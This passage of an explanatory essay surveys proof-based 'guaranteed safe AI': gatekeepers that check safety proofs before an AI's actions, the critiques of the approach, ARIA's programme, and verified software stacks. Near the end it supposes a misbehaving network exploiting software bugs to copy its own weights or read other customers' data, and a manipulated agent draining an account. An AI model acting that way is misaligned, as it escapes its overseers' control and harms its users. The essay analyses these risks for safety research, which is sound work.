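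Tegmark and Omohundro argued in 2023 that proof is the only reliable way to control AI systems more capable than people, because no amount of intelligence lets a system do what is provably impossible. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches with three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings;
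- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that world model.

A proof can be about a model's actions instead of its weights. In a comment on Ammann's article *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Omohundro doubts that proofs about the weights of today's large models are practical. He proposes putting a "gatekeeper" between the model and the world. The model can compute in any way, but it must supply both a proposed action and a proof that the action is safe. The gatekeeper is a small program that checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails.

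Suppose a model controls an electricity grid in which no cable may exceed 90 °C. The world model can't predict a cable's exact temperature, but it gives a range that is sure to include it. For one proposed setting, the range is 60 to 85 °C, so the gatekeeper allows the setting. For another, the range is 70 to 95 °C, so the gatekeeper refuses, even though the cable might have stayed at 80 °C. The method can reject safe actions, but it never accepts an unsafe one as long as the true temperature lies within the range.

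Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* describes another route, replacing the network with an ordinary program. In a small demonstration, an automatic tool examined a network that had learned to add and wrote Python code for the method it found. The researchers then proved in Dafny that this method adds any numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. Tegmark concludes that the law should ban artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds.

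### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Ammann's article is a response to a 2024 critique by Andrew Dickson, among others. Dickson's central objection is that proofs apply to symbols, while the dangers are in the physical world. Companies have spent heavily on self-driving cars but have no proof that the cars will not crash, because the cars' models of the road are approximate. The most feared risks are even harder to model. Dickson argued that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on an entire human body, starting from measurements that nobody can make. If such work needs help from extremely capable AI, that help may arrive too late.

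Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* similarly argues that scientists can hardly specify which genetic sequences are safe, because they don't know the function of about 40% of human RNA.

Advocates answer that the critics ask for too much. According to Martinez Suñe, the aim is a measurable limit on the probability of harm, not a failure rate of zero. Ammann adds that a model can be reliable without being exact, as with the range of cable temperatures. The guarantee may also cover only the next few moments, if a simpler controller can take over whenever the system nears a state from which it couldn't safely recover. A monitor can trigger the same switch if measurements depart from the model's predictions.

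Ammann proposes checking only whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. This would be far easier than simulating a body, but cautious enough to block some useful gene therapies too. Ammann admits that the full proposal is beyond current abilities. Under Omohundro's simpler proposal, a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the synthesis machine would make only those. This removes the need to predict what a sequence does, but the board would still have to decide what is safe.

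These replies are persuasive for systems with a narrow job and well-understood physics. Ammann names electricity grids and supply chains as good candidates, but says the approach is unpromising for chatbots because natural language is too open to specify safety formally. That concession covers most of what language models do. A commenter who had attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper complained that advocates use closed, well-understood domains to show that the approach is feasible, but powerful general AI to show that it matters.

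ARIA's programme began in 2024 to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that the programme would stop investing in specialised AI systems and expand its mathematical tools instead, because general-purpose AI had improved quickly. By May 2026, Ammann also considered timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Ammann expects that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust will concentrate in the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit.

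### What a verified stack offers without a behavioural specification

The main benefit of full-stack verification would be that developers' test results apply to the deployed service. A stack that provably matches the tested version bit for bit would rule out faults such as the miscompiled top-k operation that affected Claude. Researchers who study a network's weights would also know that their findings apply to the network in use. The tests could still miss dangerous behaviour.

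A verified stack would also limit what a misbehaving network could do to the computer that runs it. The network outputs scores, and the surrounding software turns them into text or commands. If that software has no exploitable bugs, the network can't use one to read another customer's data or copy its own weights to another machine. Commenters on Ammann's article disagreed about how much this matters. One welcomed better software security but said "it's not really an AI safety agenda". Another replied that a safety plan could collapse if someone stole a copy of a powerful model.

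Some useful limits can be specified without defining good behaviour. Suppose an AI agent can make payments only through a program that refuses any payment that would take the day's total above £100. The specification fits on one line, and a proof that the program meets it holds whatever the network outputs. The limit would stop a manipulated agent from emptying the account at once, but the agent could still spend £100 a day on things its owner never wanted.
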